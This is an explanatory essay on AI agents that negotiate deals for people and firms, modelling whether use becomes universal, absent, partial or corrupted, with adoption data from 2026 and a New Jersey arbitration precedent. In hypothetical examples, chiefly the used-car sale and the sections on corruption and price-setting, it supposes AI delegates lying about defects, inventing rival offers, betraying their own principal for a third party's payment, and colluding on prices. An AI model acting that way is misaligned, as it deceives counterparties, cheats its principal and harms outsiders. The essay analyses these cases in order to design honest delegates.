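# AI delegates in deals: universal use, no use, or corruption into deception

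## What AI delegates are and which outcomes are in question

An AI delegate is an AI agent that negotiates or acts in a deal for a person or firm, called its principal, with authority to make or accept offers. The other side of the deal, called the counterparty, may be a human or another delegate. Large companies have used such agents in deals with suppliers since at least 2023, and a small share of shoppers now let one buy things for them. Nobody knows how far the practice will spread. Everyone might eventually use a delegate, almost no one might, or delegates that started out protecting their principals might begin deceiving the people they deal with.

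For example, the seller of a used car might accept anything above $8,000, and the buyer might pay up to $10,000. Economists call these limits reservation prices. Any price between them leaves both better off, so they have $2,000 of gain to share, but neither knows the other's limit.

Suppose the buyer and seller both have honest delegates. The seller's delegate sends the service record and accident history. The buyer's delegate checks them against public registers and looks up local sale prices for similar cars. Neither delegate reveals its principal's limit, and after a few offers they settle near $9,000, perhaps within minutes.

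Without delegates, the buyer and seller of a car negotiate in person. The buyer has only a rough idea of what similar cars sell for, and the seller mentions another interested buyer who may not exist. The negotiation takes an afternoon, and sometimes they fail to agree even though some price would have suited both.

When both sides use deceptive delegates, the seller's delegate falsely writes that the car has never had an accident, and the buyer's delegate invents a cheaper car across town. Neither side can trust the other's claims, so each pays for checks or discounts everything the other says. The buyer may pay $9,500 for a damaged car, or both may walk away from a deal that would have been good for them.

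### Delegates, advisors and mediators

An AI delegate has the authority to act for its user, while an advisor only makes recommendations. An advisor might tell a buyer that $9,400 is too much, but the buyer decides what to offer. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) made this distinction in a bargaining experiment with 243 people, in which an Advisor recommended moves to the user and a Delegate acted in the user's place.

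Whether a product is a delegate can depend on its settings. In October 2026 Walmart announced "Agent Profiles", which let shoppers give an AI agent a spending limit or insist on approving each transaction, according to The Indian Express' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*. The first setting makes the agent a delegate, and the second makes it closer to an advisor that also fills in the forms.

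A principal who gives a delegate authority has to accept what the delegate agrees to. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* describes new terms at the retailer Target, under which anything an agent buys on a shopper's behalf counts as authorised by the shopper, even if the agent made a mistake.

Who the agent works for also matters. A car buyer who asks the dealer's chatbot whether $9,400 is a fair price is consulting an agent that works for the seller. Shops' own assistants, such as Amazon's Rufus and Walmart's Sparky, guide customers but leave the final purchase to them. The Paypers' *Riskified report key takeaways*, a summary of research by a fraud-prevention company, separates these from assistants that compare many shops and may buy for the consumer.

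A neutral mediator, finally, acts for neither side. It hears from both and suggests terms, and each side remains free to refuse.

### Defensive use, and where deception begins

Defensive use means using a delegate to find good terms and to protect its principal against deception and pressure, without deceiving the other side. In the car sale, this includes checking the mileage against old inspection records, ignoring the seller's announcement that the offer expires at six o'clock, and keeping the buyer's $10,000 limit private. If the seller's delegate asks for the limit, the buyer's delegate can decline without lying by saying that it doesn't discuss limits.

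An honest delegate can also bargain hard. The buyer's delegate may open at $8,200, refuse to move for a while, or threaten to leave if it really would.

Deception begins with false statements. These include "My client cannot pay more than $9,000" when the client can, and a "final offer" that isn't final. Many human negotiators would call the first ordinary bluffing. People customarily tolerate such claims far more than a lie about an accident, and they probably do less harm, but defensive use excludes all of them.

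Silence is harder to classify. A seller's delegate that keeps quiet about a failing gearbox is withholding information, just as the buyer's delegate is when it keeps quiet about the $10,000. But the gearbox fault is a fact about the thing for sale, and many legal systems oblige sellers to disclose at least some defects. True statements can also mislead. A delegate deceives the buyer if it says "The engine is only two years old" to make them believe that the whole car is sound, even if the statement is accurate.

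Corruption is a delegate's shift from defensive use to deceiving or exploiting other people or its own principal, no matter who causes the shift. The seller might tell the delegate to hide the accident. The developer might have trained it to get high prices and, in doing so, also taught it to lie. Or a dealer might pay the company that runs the buyer's delegate to steer buyers to that dealer, in which case the victim is the delegate's own principal.

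Corruption does not exclude the other two outcomes. Universal use and no use describe how many people bring a delegate to deals, while corruption describes what the delegates do there. Everyone might use a delegate, with every delegate lying, which is arguably the worst combination. Corruption might also lead to no use, if people stop dealing with delegates they cannot believe.

### Why the outcome depends on what others choose

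An outcome lasts only if no one can gain by changing only their own choice. Game theorists call such an outcome an equilibrium, which need not be good for anybody. The invented figures below show what each side might gain from the car sale on average, after a $50 fee for each delegate and allowing for lost time and failed deals.

| What the two sides bring | What they gain |
|---|---|
| An honest delegate each | $950 each |
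| No delegate on either side | $700 each |
| An honest delegate against no delegate | $650 with the delegate, $700 without |
| A deceptive delegate against an honest one | $1,250 for the deceptive side, $200 for the honest side |
| A deceptive delegate each | $500 each |

Suppose the buyer and seller will each bring a delegate and choose only whether it is honest or deceptive. If the buyer's delegate is honest, the seller gets $1,250 by deceiving and $950 by being honest. If the buyer's delegate is deceptive, the seller gets $500 by deceiving and $200 by being honest. The seller gets $300 more by deceiving in either case, and the same is true for the buyer. So both deceive and get $500 each, although they would have gotten $950 each if both had been honest. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player has one choice that is best for them whatever the other does, but both end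 up worse off than if neither had made it.

Now rule out deception and let each person choose between an honest delegate and none. The figures assume that delegates save money mainly by exchanging records with each other, so a lone delegate costs $50 and earns nothing back. If the seller brings one, the buyer does better to bring one as well ($950 against $700). If the seller comes without, so should the buyer ($700 against $650). Both patterns are equilibria. This is a coordination game, in which each player wants to match the other, and two people can stay stuck at $700 simply because each expects the other to turn up alone. (If a lone delegate paid for itself, say by checking prices, the pattern without delegates would fall apart.)

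The two games need different solutions. In the coordination game, each side only has to become confident that the other will bring an honest delegate. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence doesn't help, because deceiving still pays $300 more. The payoffs themselves have to change, for example through a penalty or a good chance of getting caught.

The table leaves out an important case, in which a person without a delegate meets a deceptive delegate. If that person would get less than $500, deceptive delegates on both sides are an equilibrium even when everybody is free to come without one. Buyer and seller would both prefer the old car park, at $700 each, but neither could return to it by acting alone.

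### A design for honest delegates

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is trying to design for the good outcome. Its series *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) proposes tools that AI might soon make possible, including "automated negotiation". *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, also from Forethought, describes how automated negotiation might work.

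The delegate first works out what the principal wants by reading the principal's background documents and asking about anything unclear. It then analyzes the dynamics of the negotiation and chooses a strategy. If something important comes up and the delegate isn't confident that it knows the principal's view, it asks the principal. Otherwise it returns with a proposal and explains why getting more would be difficult.

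The delegates negotiate through a neutral mediator. A trusted third party would run the mediator or, where the stakes are higher, it might be a cryptographically secure system with open code. The mediator can receive private information from each side without passing it on, and it looks for terms that both will like. In the car sale, it would learn both limits, $8,000 and $10,000, reveal neither to the other side, and suggest a price of about $9,000.

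If the mediator always splits the difference, each side has a reason to misreport its limit. A buyer who reports a limit of $8,800 gets the car for $8,400 and saves $600. But if the seller also misreports, giving a limit of $9,200, the two limits no longer overlap and the mediator finds no deal. Forethought accepts that this problem has no complete solution, because impossibility theorems imply that misreporting to the mediator will sometimes benefit a party unless one gives up many deals that would have been good for both sides. It hopes for arrangements in which lying seldom helps, or helps only a little, or in which the parties can't easily tell when it would.

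Forethought also acknowledges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not exist yet, and that no one knows how to make an AI system reliably serve its principal's real interests rather than please the principal in the short term. It therefore suggests starting with small matters, such as the office thermostat. The proposal is only a design, and it does not establish that people would adopt such delegates or that the delegates would stay honest under competition.

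Forethought also warns that coordination tools can serve bad ends, such as price-fixing, crime rings and even coup plots, especially when the tools keep information secret. It worries, too, that people may become more selfish if automated systems replace the social habits that now reward decent behaviour. It judges that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm, but it isn't yet confident which ones.

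Honesty between delegates does not rule out price-setting. Delegates for several car dealers could be truthful with one another while agreeing never to sell below $9,500, at the expense of every buyer in town. This is also corruption, because it exploits outsiders.

### How far people use delegates in late 2026

Few consumers use AI agents to make purchases yet. Caila Schwartz, who studies shoppers' use of AI agents for the software company Salesforce, said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* on 28 November 2026 that only about 8% of shoppers had used an agent to buy something for them. Many more had used AI to research products and find discounts. That month, IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* reported a Salesforce survey that found the same 8%, and also found that 31% of consumers had at least tried a personal agent.

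Agents' share of orders is even smaller, as one would expect, since a person who has tried an agent once still makes most purchases without it. Accertify, a fraud-prevention company, found agent orders at 55% of the retailers it examined over the Black Friday period, but agents made well under 1% of all purchases, according to COINTURK's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı*. Agent orders are growing very fast, however. Forter, another fraud-prevention company, counted 115 times as many between Thanksgiving and the following Sunday as a year earlier.

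The sums are also small. The research firm eMarketer forecasts that agents will complete $1.44 billion of US online retail sales from end to end in 2026, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. By comparison, Salesforce expected $84 billion of US online sales in the week of Black Friday.

Even these figures probably overstate how much AI delegates negotiate. A shopping agent that finds a pair of trainers and pays the listed price counts as a delegate because it has authority to accept an offer, but it does not bargain with anyone.

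Large firms use AI delegates for actual bargaining with their suppliers. Walmart, an early case, was using a chatbot from Pactum in April 2023 to settle smaller contracts with suppliers of equipment for its own use, as Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported. Pactum said the chatbot had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers simultaneously and saved it 3% on average. According to the same report, about three quarters of the suppliers preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

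The practice has since spread, at least according to the vendor. Pactum (2026) said in May that more than 50 of the world's largest enterprises rely on its agents, and named the drug company AstraZeneca as a customer. In June, Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026) cited Pactum's website for the claim that Walmart had used its bots to extend payment terms across thousands of suppliers. Pactum has an incentive to overstate its numbers, and a customer count reveals little about what share of those customers' contracts the agents handle.

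None of these accounts mentions a delegate on the supplier's side. The typical negotiation with an AI delegate in 2026 therefore seems to be between software acting for a very large buyer and a supplier's sales staff.

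## How one side's choice to use a delegate changes the other side's

In the car sale, an honest delegate was worth its fee only if the other side had one too. People who deal with strangers seldom know in advance whether the other side will have one, so they have to decide based on how common delegates are.

Bringing a delegate to a deal is an either-or choice whose payoff depends on how many other people choose the same way. The economist Thomas Schelling analysed such choices in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973). Many hockey players at the time went without helmets even though they thought it foolish. One told Newsweek that he didn't wear one because the others didn't, and that nobody would mind if the league made everyone wear one. His other examples include getting vaccinated and carrying a gun.

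### A model with two choices

The small model below is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result. People from one large population meet in random pairs to make a deal. Before they meet, each decides whether to bring an honest delegate or come alone. A deal between two people who come alone counts as 0, so every other figure is a gain or loss compared with a world without delegates. Four letters describe the rest:

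- c is the cost of a delegate, including the fee, the time it takes to instruct it and any discomfort at giving up control.
- u is what a user gains, before that cost, when the counterparty has no delegate.
- v is what a person without a delegate loses when the counterparty has one.
- w is what each side gains, before the cost, when both have one.

| | Counterparty has no delegate | Counterparty has a delegate |
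|---|---|---|
| Without a delegate | 0 | −v |
| With a delegate | u − c | w − c |

Bringing a delegate against someone who comes alone changes a side's result from 0 to u − c. If u is at most c, neither side gains by being the first to bring one, so it is an equilibrium for both to come alone.

When one side has a delegate, bringing one too changes the other side's result from −v to w − c, an improvement of w + v − c. If w + v is at least c, nobody gains by being the first to give up their delegate, so universal use is an equilibrium. The loss v helps sustain universal use, because people may keep a delegate mainly to avoid being the only one without.

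Both conditions can hold at once. Suppose a share n of the population uses delegates. A user can then expect n(w − c) + (1 − n)(u − c) from the next deal, and a non-user can expect −nv. The advantage of having a delegate is the difference between the two:

u − c + n(w + v − u)

If u is below c and w + v is above it, the advantage is negative when nobody uses a delegate and positive when everybody does. It is zero at the tipping share:

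n* = (c − u) / (w + v − u)

When the share of people using delegates is above the tipping share, having a delegate is worthwhile, so more people get one. Below it, users do better to stop. For honest delegates in the car sale, c was $50, u and v were zero, and w was $300, so the tipping share was one sixth.

A delegate is worth w + v against another delegate and u against a person without one. If w + v is larger than u, each new user makes delegates more attractive to everyone else, and economists call the choices strategic complements. If u is larger, each new user makes them less attractive, and the choices are strategic substitutes.

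### Two stable outcomes

Let c = 2, u = 1, v = 1 and w = 3. With these payoffs, delegates help mostly by working with each other, for example by exchanging records. A lone user would get 1 − 2 = −1, so nobody wants to start. If everyone has a delegate, each person gets 3 − 2 = 1, and anyone who gave theirs up would get −1. So no use and universal use are both stable, and the tipping share is (2 − 1) / (3 + 1 − 1), or one third.

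When 20% of people use delegates, a user's expected payoff is −0.6 and a non-user's is −0.2, so use shrinks. At 50%, users can expect 0 and non-users −0.5, so use spreads. But even then, users are only as well off as they would be in a world without delegates, and non-users are worse off. Nobody gains until more than half the population has a delegate, so universal use is hard to reach voluntarily, although everyone would prefer it to no use.

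*Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes tipping as the dynamic counterpart of multiple equilibria and traces the idea to Schelling's work on segregated neighbourhoods. Households stayed or left depending on who their neighbours were, so a neighbourhood could shift quickly from one seemingly steady state to another.

*Indirect tipping* (2026) used populations of language-model agents to measure how large a committed group must be to move the others from one convention to another. The critical size depended on which two conventions were competing as well as on the population. A tipping share found for one kind of deal, such as one third, is therefore a poor guide to another.

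### Everyone adopts and everyone loses

Now let c = 1, u = 3, v = 3 and w = 0, so that delegates only move money from one side to the other. If only one side uses a delegate, it takes 3 from the counterparty, but if both do, the effects cancel out.

Using a delegate improves a side's result from 0 to 2 against a person alone, and from −3 to −1 against another delegate. Because the improvement is 2 either way, everyone adopts a delegate and ends at −1, which is worse than the 0 they would get if nobody did. Delegates that bargain hard are enough to produce this prisoner's dilemma, even without deception.

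Schelling, who extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players, looked at how many people must hold back before they are better off than if nobody did. Here, people without delegates get −3n, where n is the share of the population using them. This exceeds −1, the payoff when everyone uses a delegate, only if n is less than a third. An agreement not to use delegates would therefore need more than two thirds of the population, and each member could still gain 2 by breaking it.

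Job applications show how this can happen outside the model. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues note in *The Coasean Singularity* that AI makes it easy to apply with a customised cover letter, which may flood employers with applications. Screening then takes more work, and employers find it harder to pick the right candidate. Each applicant may be right to use an agent even though the result is worse for applicants and employers together.

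*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) contains a similar model, in which investment institutions choose between AI and human-driven strategies. In its "Red Queen equilibrium", the AI users' net gains over the market add up to zero, but they keep spending more on AI because any institution that stopped upgrading would fall behind the others. More institutions adopt AI than would be best for society, though some adoption is better than none because it makes prices more accurate.

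The same could well be true of delegates, because one that bargains hard for its principal may also save time or find a deal that two people would have missed. With c = 1, everyone having a delegate would be better than nobody having one whenever w is above 1. So whether mass adoption is a waste depends on how much delegates add to a deal rather than how much of it they win for their principals.

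### Partial use

A delegate can also benefit the person on the other side. The seller's delegate might assemble the car's service history and draft a clear contract, which the buyer gets for free. If the buyer also brings a delegate, that delegate mostly repeats the work.

If c = 2, u = 3, v = −1 and w = 1, neither no use nor universal use can last. The negative v means that a person without a delegate gains 1 from meeting someone who has one. If nobody has a delegate, the first user gets 3 − 2 = 1, so use spreads. If everybody has one, each person gets 1 − 2 = −1 but could get 1 without a delegate, so people start to give theirs up.

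The advantage of having a delegate is now 1 − 3n, which is zero when one third of people use one. At that share, users and non-users can both expect a gain of one third. Above it, people do better without a delegate, and below it they do better with one, so use settles at one third. The formula for the tipping share gives the same number, but here the population moves towards it instead of away from it, because w + v is smaller than u.

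Partial use is thus a fourth possible outcome, alongside universal use, no use and corruption. It can last rather than lead to universal use. It can also arise without differences in wealth or technical skill, since everyone in the model is identical. For example, each person might bring a delegate to a third of their deals.

With these numbers, the population's average gain is also highest when one third of people use delegates. An additional user gives 1 to each non-user they meet but takes 2 from each user they meet, and these effects balance when there are twice as many non-users as users. With other numbers, the population could end up with too many delegates or too few.

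The bargaining experiment by Zhu and colleagues offers the closest evidence that people can gain from other people's delegates. Participants traded chips in groups of three and could choose on each turn whether to let an AI delegate act for them. The researchers measured each person's gain as a share of the most the game allowed. In games where the delegate was available, people who never used it to make an offer averaged 0.218, while those who did averaged 0.201. People in earlier groups without AI averaged 0.179.

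This is weak evidence. The non-users' lead over the earlier groups was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054), and clearly was not after a correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.16). Participants also chose whether to use the Delegate, so good bargainers may have been more likely to play without it. Zhu and colleagues suspect that this explains at least part of the difference. In games with the Advisor, about as many good AI-proposed trades went through as in games with the Delegate, yet non-users did no better than people in the earlier groups.

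They nonetheless describe adoption as a social dilemma, because the person who delegates gives up control while others share the benefit. In the model, the discomfort of giving up control is part of c. If it is large enough, too few people will use delegates even when each additional user would help the group.

### What moves a population from one outcome to another

If delegates are strategic complements, the share of people who use them at the start can determine whether everyone or no one ends up using them, even if the people and the technology are identical. For example, if the tipping share is one third, use falls to zero in a population that starts at 30% and becomes universal in one that starts at 40%.

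People often have to decide whether to use a delegate before they can see what others have chosen. They then act on the share of people they expect to use one, and that expectation can be self-fulfilling. Schelling noted that when a choice is hard to reverse, people speculate about what others will do, because someone who joins early loses out if the practice never reaches critical mass. A firm that has to rebuild its purchasing system around delegates may therefore wait, even if it would like everyone to switch.

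*The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models firms deploying generative AI and describes a middle range in which expectations are self-fulfilling in this way. The firms affect each other through their payrolls because workers spend their wages on the firms' products. The range narrows when wages adjust.

A falling cost can make adoption sudden. The table keeps u = 1, v = 1 and w = 3 and changes only c.

| Cost of a delegate | Stable outcomes |
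|---|---|
| Above 4 | No use |
| 3 | No use and universal use, with a tipping share of two thirds |
| 2 | No use and universal use, with a tipping share of one third |
| 1.5 | No use and universal use, with a tipping share of one sixth |
| Below 1 | Universal use |

The cost could fall from 4 to just above 1 without anyone adopting a delegate. A small further drop would then lead everyone to adopt. A provider could also give delegates away until everyone had one, then raise the price. As long as the total cost stayed below 4, nobody would gain by giving theirs up alone. But if the cost were above 3, everyone would be worse off than if nobody had a delegate. Competition between providers would make this pricing strategy harder to carry out.

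When delegates only move money from one side to the other, lowering their cost reduces the waste but doesn't change who uses them. In the example of partial use, the share of users rises gradually from one third to two thirds as the cost falls from c = 2 to c = 1.

Delegates may well get cheaper. Shahidi and colleagues note that software costs almost nothing to copy, and that providers may offer agents for free and earn money from advertising. But they add that if an agent performs better with more computing power, its price could rise with the stakes of the deal. Delegates might then become nearly free for small purchases but stay expensive for large ones.

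Unequal access can prevent universal use or make it unfair. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) distinguish inequality in whether people can get an agent, how good it is and how many they can run. They expect broad access to basic agents but continued inequality in the most valuable uses.

Suppose only half the population can get a delegate. If delegates only transfer money (c = 1, u = 3, v = 3, w = 0), those with access get 0.5 on average and those without get −1.5. Everyone would get −1 if all had access, so the restriction halves the total waste but leaves the excluded half worse off. If delegates are complements with a tipping share of one third, access for half the population is enough to sustain use among those who have it. If only a quarter had access, they would give up their delegates.

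Once everyone has a delegate, differences in the delegates' quality matter. In retail price negotiations, buyers with weaker agents paid around 2% more than buyers whose agents matched the seller's, according to Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*.

Unequal results can also discourage people from using AI agents. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which a group had to reach a shared goal or risk a loss. Groups whose members acted through agents succeeded more often, and in a related simulation, choosing a ready-made agent did best in the long run. But individual gains in the experiments were very unequal, which may be why most participants said afterwards that they would rather play for themselves.

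Whom people deal with also matters. For a supplier whose main customer always negotiates through an AI delegate, n is effectively 1, however rare delegates are elsewhere, so the supplier only has to compare w + v with c. Suppliers seem not to have responded to Walmart's chatbot with delegates of their own. One possible reason is that v is small or even negative for them, since most reportedly preferred the chatbot to a human negotiator.

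Schelling gives an example of how much position can matter. Each person has a 60-watt bulb but needs 100 watts to read by, and a neighbour's bulb gives them half as much light as their own. In a circle, everyone has two neighbours and gets 120 watts, so all the lights stay on. In a line, the people at the ends get only 90 watts and switch off. Their neighbours then do the same, and so on until the whole line is dark. Delegates could disappear along a supply chain in the same way if each firm found one worthwhile only when both its supplier and its customer had one.

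Use can also fall because the population changes. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models people who choose between an AI that can only cooperate and one that leaves them free to cheat. Some people are selfish, while others are willing to cooperate if they expect the other side to. The restricted AI makes a promise to cooperate believable, so it can produce cooperation that would not otherwise occur. But selfish people can exploit its users and earn more, and in the model higher earners become more common. Eventually there are too few cooperative people to sustain demand for the restricted AI, and its use falls to zero. This would probably take a long time in practice, since people's characters change more slowly than their software.

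The low use of delegates in 2026 could mean that use is stuck below a tipping share, at the start of a wasteful race, or on its way to a partial level. The direction of change is more informative, because use should shrink when it is below a tipping share. Orders placed through agents are growing very fast, so an agent is probably already worth using for some shoppers, whatever others do. This growth is only weak evidence about agents that bargain.

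### What the two choices leave out

The model treats every deal as a single meeting between strangers, but two firms that negotiate every month can respond to each other's earlier choices. If delegates only moved money from one firm to the other, the firms could agree to negotiate in person, and each could bring a delegate the next month if the other broke the agreement. Firms that deal repeatedly might therefore avoid using delegates where strangers would all use them.

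In the model, the stakes are also the same in every deal. Suppose u = 1, v = 1 and w = 3 describe the sale of a used car, and a delegate costs 2. If the gains and losses are three times as large, u is above the cost and everyone uses a delegate. If they are a third as large, w + v is below the cost and nobody does. The same people might therefore all use delegates when buying houses but not when buying bicycles.

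The payoffs can also change as use spreads. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) models delegating work to AI and finds that the quality of the results may improve at first, then decline as errors spread and people lose the ability to check them. If delegates followed this pattern, the advantage of having one could rise and then fall. Use might then accelerate once a small share of parties had delegates, but stall at a larger share.

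The model's largest omission is deception. Every delegate in it is honest, and universal use is stable only in the sense that nobody would rather negotiate without a delegate. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) defines a similar "adoption equilibrium" for sellers, in which each prefers an AI agent to setting prices manually but might do better with some other strategy. Likewise, a person who would never give up a delegate might swap it for one that lies, as the buyer and seller of the car each could to gain an extra $300. The model therefore has to include deceptive delegates as a third choice.

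Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) found in *The Poisoned Apple Effect* that one side may gain by releasing a delegate that neither side ends up using, because the delegate's availability changes which market rules a regulator chooses.

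## Delegation as commitment, and the example of lawyers

Besides checking facts, exchanging records or bargaining hard, a delegate can help its principal by being unable to give way. Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that if one negotiator cannot concede any further, the other has to concede or lose the deal. A negotiator can therefore gain by giving up the freedom to back down, as long as the other side can see that they have done so. Game theorists call such a restriction a commitment.

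Schelling saw two ways an agent can provide a commitment. The principal can give the agent instructions that are hard to change and let the other side see them, or leave the matter to an agent with different incentives. A motorist who threatens to sue over a small accident may be bluffing, but an insurance company has to carry out such threats to protect its reputation in later claims.

### A price floor

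Suppose an item costs its seller $40 and is worth $100 to a buyer. If they split the gain evenly, the price is $70 and each gains $30.

Now the seller sends a delegate that cannot accept less than $85, and the buyer knows it. The buyer can pay $85 and gain $15, or walk away with nothing. A buyer who cares only about money will pay, and the seller gains $45. The seller hasn't deceived the buyer, since the delegate really can't go lower.

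The buyer could do the same with a delegate that cannot pay more than $55.

| | Buyer is flexible | Buyer has a $55 ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is flexible | $30 each | Seller $15, buyer $45 |
| Seller has an $85 floor | Seller $45, buyer $15 | No deal, $0 each |

If both sides bind their delegates, no price satisfies both, and each loses the $30 it would have gained from an even split.

The best choice here depends on what the other side does, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. Binding a delegate raises a side's gain from $30 to $45 against a flexible counterparty, but lowers it from $15 to nothing against a bound one. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The game has two equilibria in which one side is bound and the other gives way. Each side would like to be the bound one, so both have a reason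 to commit first.

If both sides must choose at the same time, there is also an equilibrium in which each binds its delegate half the time. Each side then gains $22.50 on average, and a quarter of the deals fail. In the previous section's model, u and v are 15 and w is −30, measured from the even split, so bound delegates are strategic substitutes. If binding costs nothing, their use settles at one half, the same share as in this equilibrium.

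### Secret or revisable instructions

The floor works only if the buyer can verify it. Any seller's delegate could claim that it can't go below $85, so a buyer who can't check has little reason to believe it. If the buyer insists on $70 and the floor is real, the deal fails.

Michael Katz analysed secret instructions more generally in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991). The counterparty has to guess the agent's instructions, and will expect the principal to have chosen whichever serve the principal best. If the agent has no costs or aims of its own, the possible outcomes are then the same as if the principals had met in person. A seller might still get $85 in a market where buyers expect to pay it, but so might a seller without a delegate.

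Changing the floor must also be expensive for the seller. Suppose the buyer can see the floor, but the seller can lower it with a short message. The buyer offers $70 and waits. The seller gains $30 by changing the instruction and nothing by leaving it alone, so the seller lowers the floor. The floor would hold against every offer below $85 only if changing it cost the seller about $45.

An ordinary price limit in an AI delegate's instructions is a weak commitment, because the user can usually rewrite it in seconds or phone the other side. A limit set by a firm that negotiates with thousands of suppliers may be more credible. If the firm gives way to one supplier, others may hear of it and hold out too, so a concession in one deal can cost it money in others.

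An AI's restrictions are a weaker commitment if the opponent only sometimes observes them, and Ao and Wu find that the restrictions then do less to change the opponent's behaviour. They note that the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, has agents publish their provider and version but does not certify how they will behave.

### Incentives in place of instructions

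A principal can also commit by choosing what the agent wants. John Vickers (1985) and, separately, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987) analysed firms whose owners reward managers partly for sales. Owners who want profit can still gain from this, because a rival that knows the manager will sell aggressively may do best to cut its own output.

Suppose two firms make the same product for $80 a unit, and the market price is $200 minus $1 for each unit they sell between them. If both firms pursue profit alone, each sells 40 units at $120 and earns $1,600. If only one owner gives the manager a suitable sales bonus, that firm sells 60 units and its rival cuts back to 30. The price is then $110, and the firm with the bonus earns $1,800 while its rival earns $900.

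The rival's owner can offer a bonus too. In the resulting equilibrium, each manager's pay depends 70% on profit and 30% on revenue. Each firm sells 48 units at $104 and earns $1,152. Both owners would prefer the $1,600 each would earn if neither offered a bonus, but if only one owner dropped the bonus, that owner would earn just $1,024. Customers benefit from the lower price.

Fershtman and Judd found the opposite when firms set prices for products that are similar but not identical. Owners then discourage their managers from chasing sales, and both firms charge more. The results differ because a firm that faces a more aggressive producer cuts its output, which helps the aggressive firm, while a firm that faces a lower price cuts its own price, which hurts the rival that lowered its price. Visible delegates could therefore make competition either fiercer or gentler.

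Visible incentives can even solve a prisoner's dilemma. In the car sale, two honest delegates earned their principals $950 each, but a deceptive one earned $1,250 against an honest one. Suppose each delegate gets full credit whenever its principal gains at least $950. It then has no reason to deceive an honest counterparty, because $1,250 brings it no more credit than $950. If the seller rewards deception, the buyer's delegate can see the change and deceive as well, so the seller ends up with $500. Fershtman, Judd and Ehud Kalai (1991) showed that publicly observable contracts can support cooperation, although each principal would defect if they played the game themselves.

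### Programs that read each other

Software might go further, because one program can inspect another before it acts. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) studies games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. In the car sale, both sides could submit a program that is honest if the other program is identical to it and deceives otherwise. If both do, each gets $950. A side that submits anything else is deceived and gets at most $500, so neither side gains by switching, even if the two will never meet again.

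The rule is fragile because two honest programs that differ by one comma would deceive each other. Ao and Wu describe later work by Cooper and colleagues (2025) in which programs simulate one another, so they can cooperate without being exact copies. AI delegates built on large language models pose a harder problem. Their behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can yet read those weights well enough to be sure what a delegate will do.

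*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) extends the idea to AI agents that prepare their commitments over time. Before they bargain, the agents can commit to some limits, delay committing until they know more, or refuse information about each other. They then either agree or lock in incompatible demands and take their outside options, which may include conflict.

Commitments in this model can be conditional. The seller's delegate in the example might have a floor of $85 but accept $70 if the buyer's delegate is also bound and has the same rule. With two such delegates, the buyer and seller would each gain $30, whereas with rigid ones they would gain nothing. But the deal would still fail if the buyer had already locked in an unconditional ceiling of $55.

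Timing can be hard because each side can refuse information. A seller who is still preparing a conditional rule may worry that the buyer will rush to announce a ceiling. The seller can remove the buyer's reason to rush by not listening, since an announcement the seller doesn't hear can't influence the seller. But the buyer can also refuse to listen, and then neither can adjust to the other. DiGiovanni does not assume that the agents will reach an equilibrium, but does assume that every commitment is fully believable and that the agents have no private information. The model therefore probably leaves out many of the ways real deals fail.

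### Lawyers in New Jersey

Lawyers are the closest human precedent with good data. From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey used final-offer arbitration to settle wage disputes between local governments and their police officers and firefighters. The employer and the union each proposed a wage increase, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two. Either side could hire a lawyer. Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl (2013), in *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, collected 814 cases and counted how often the employer won.

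| Who had a lawyer | Cases | Employer won |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 61 | 41% |
| Union only | 253 | 19% |
| Employer only | 79 | 71% |
| Both sides | 421 | 45% |

Each side did better when it had a lawyer and the other side did not. When both had lawyers, the employer won about as often as when neither did, and the difference between the two rates, 41% and 45%, was not statistically significant. This matches the case in the previous section where delegates only transfer money between the sides (u = v and w = 0).

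Ashenfelter and colleagues controlled for the offers in the 620 cases where they knew them, since sides with lawyers might simply have made more reasonable ones. A lawyer still raised a side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They estimated that an employer's lawyer lowered the wage increase that arbitrators favoured by about 2.5 percentage points, and a union's lawyer raised it by 2.1. Lawyers charged unions about $5,000 a case and employers up to $15,000. A permanent 1% raise was worth perhaps $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so hiring a lawyer paid off even for groups as small as five to ten employees.

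The use of lawyers in arbitration spread slowly over 18 years. Both sides had lawyers in 30% of cases in 1978 and in 67% of cases from 1990 to 1995, and by the end of the period each side hired one about 90% of the time. Employers may have learned to hire lawyers after losing cases. Of the employers new to arbitration, 57% had a lawyer, compared with 68% of those with at least four earlier cases, although this trend was only weakly significant. The move to nearly universal use apparently did not change the results much.

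Lawyers may have helped early on. Between 1978 and 1983, employers with lawyers offered raises about 0.6 percentage points higher, which suggests the lawyers talked them out of unrealistic offers. This effect later disappeared.

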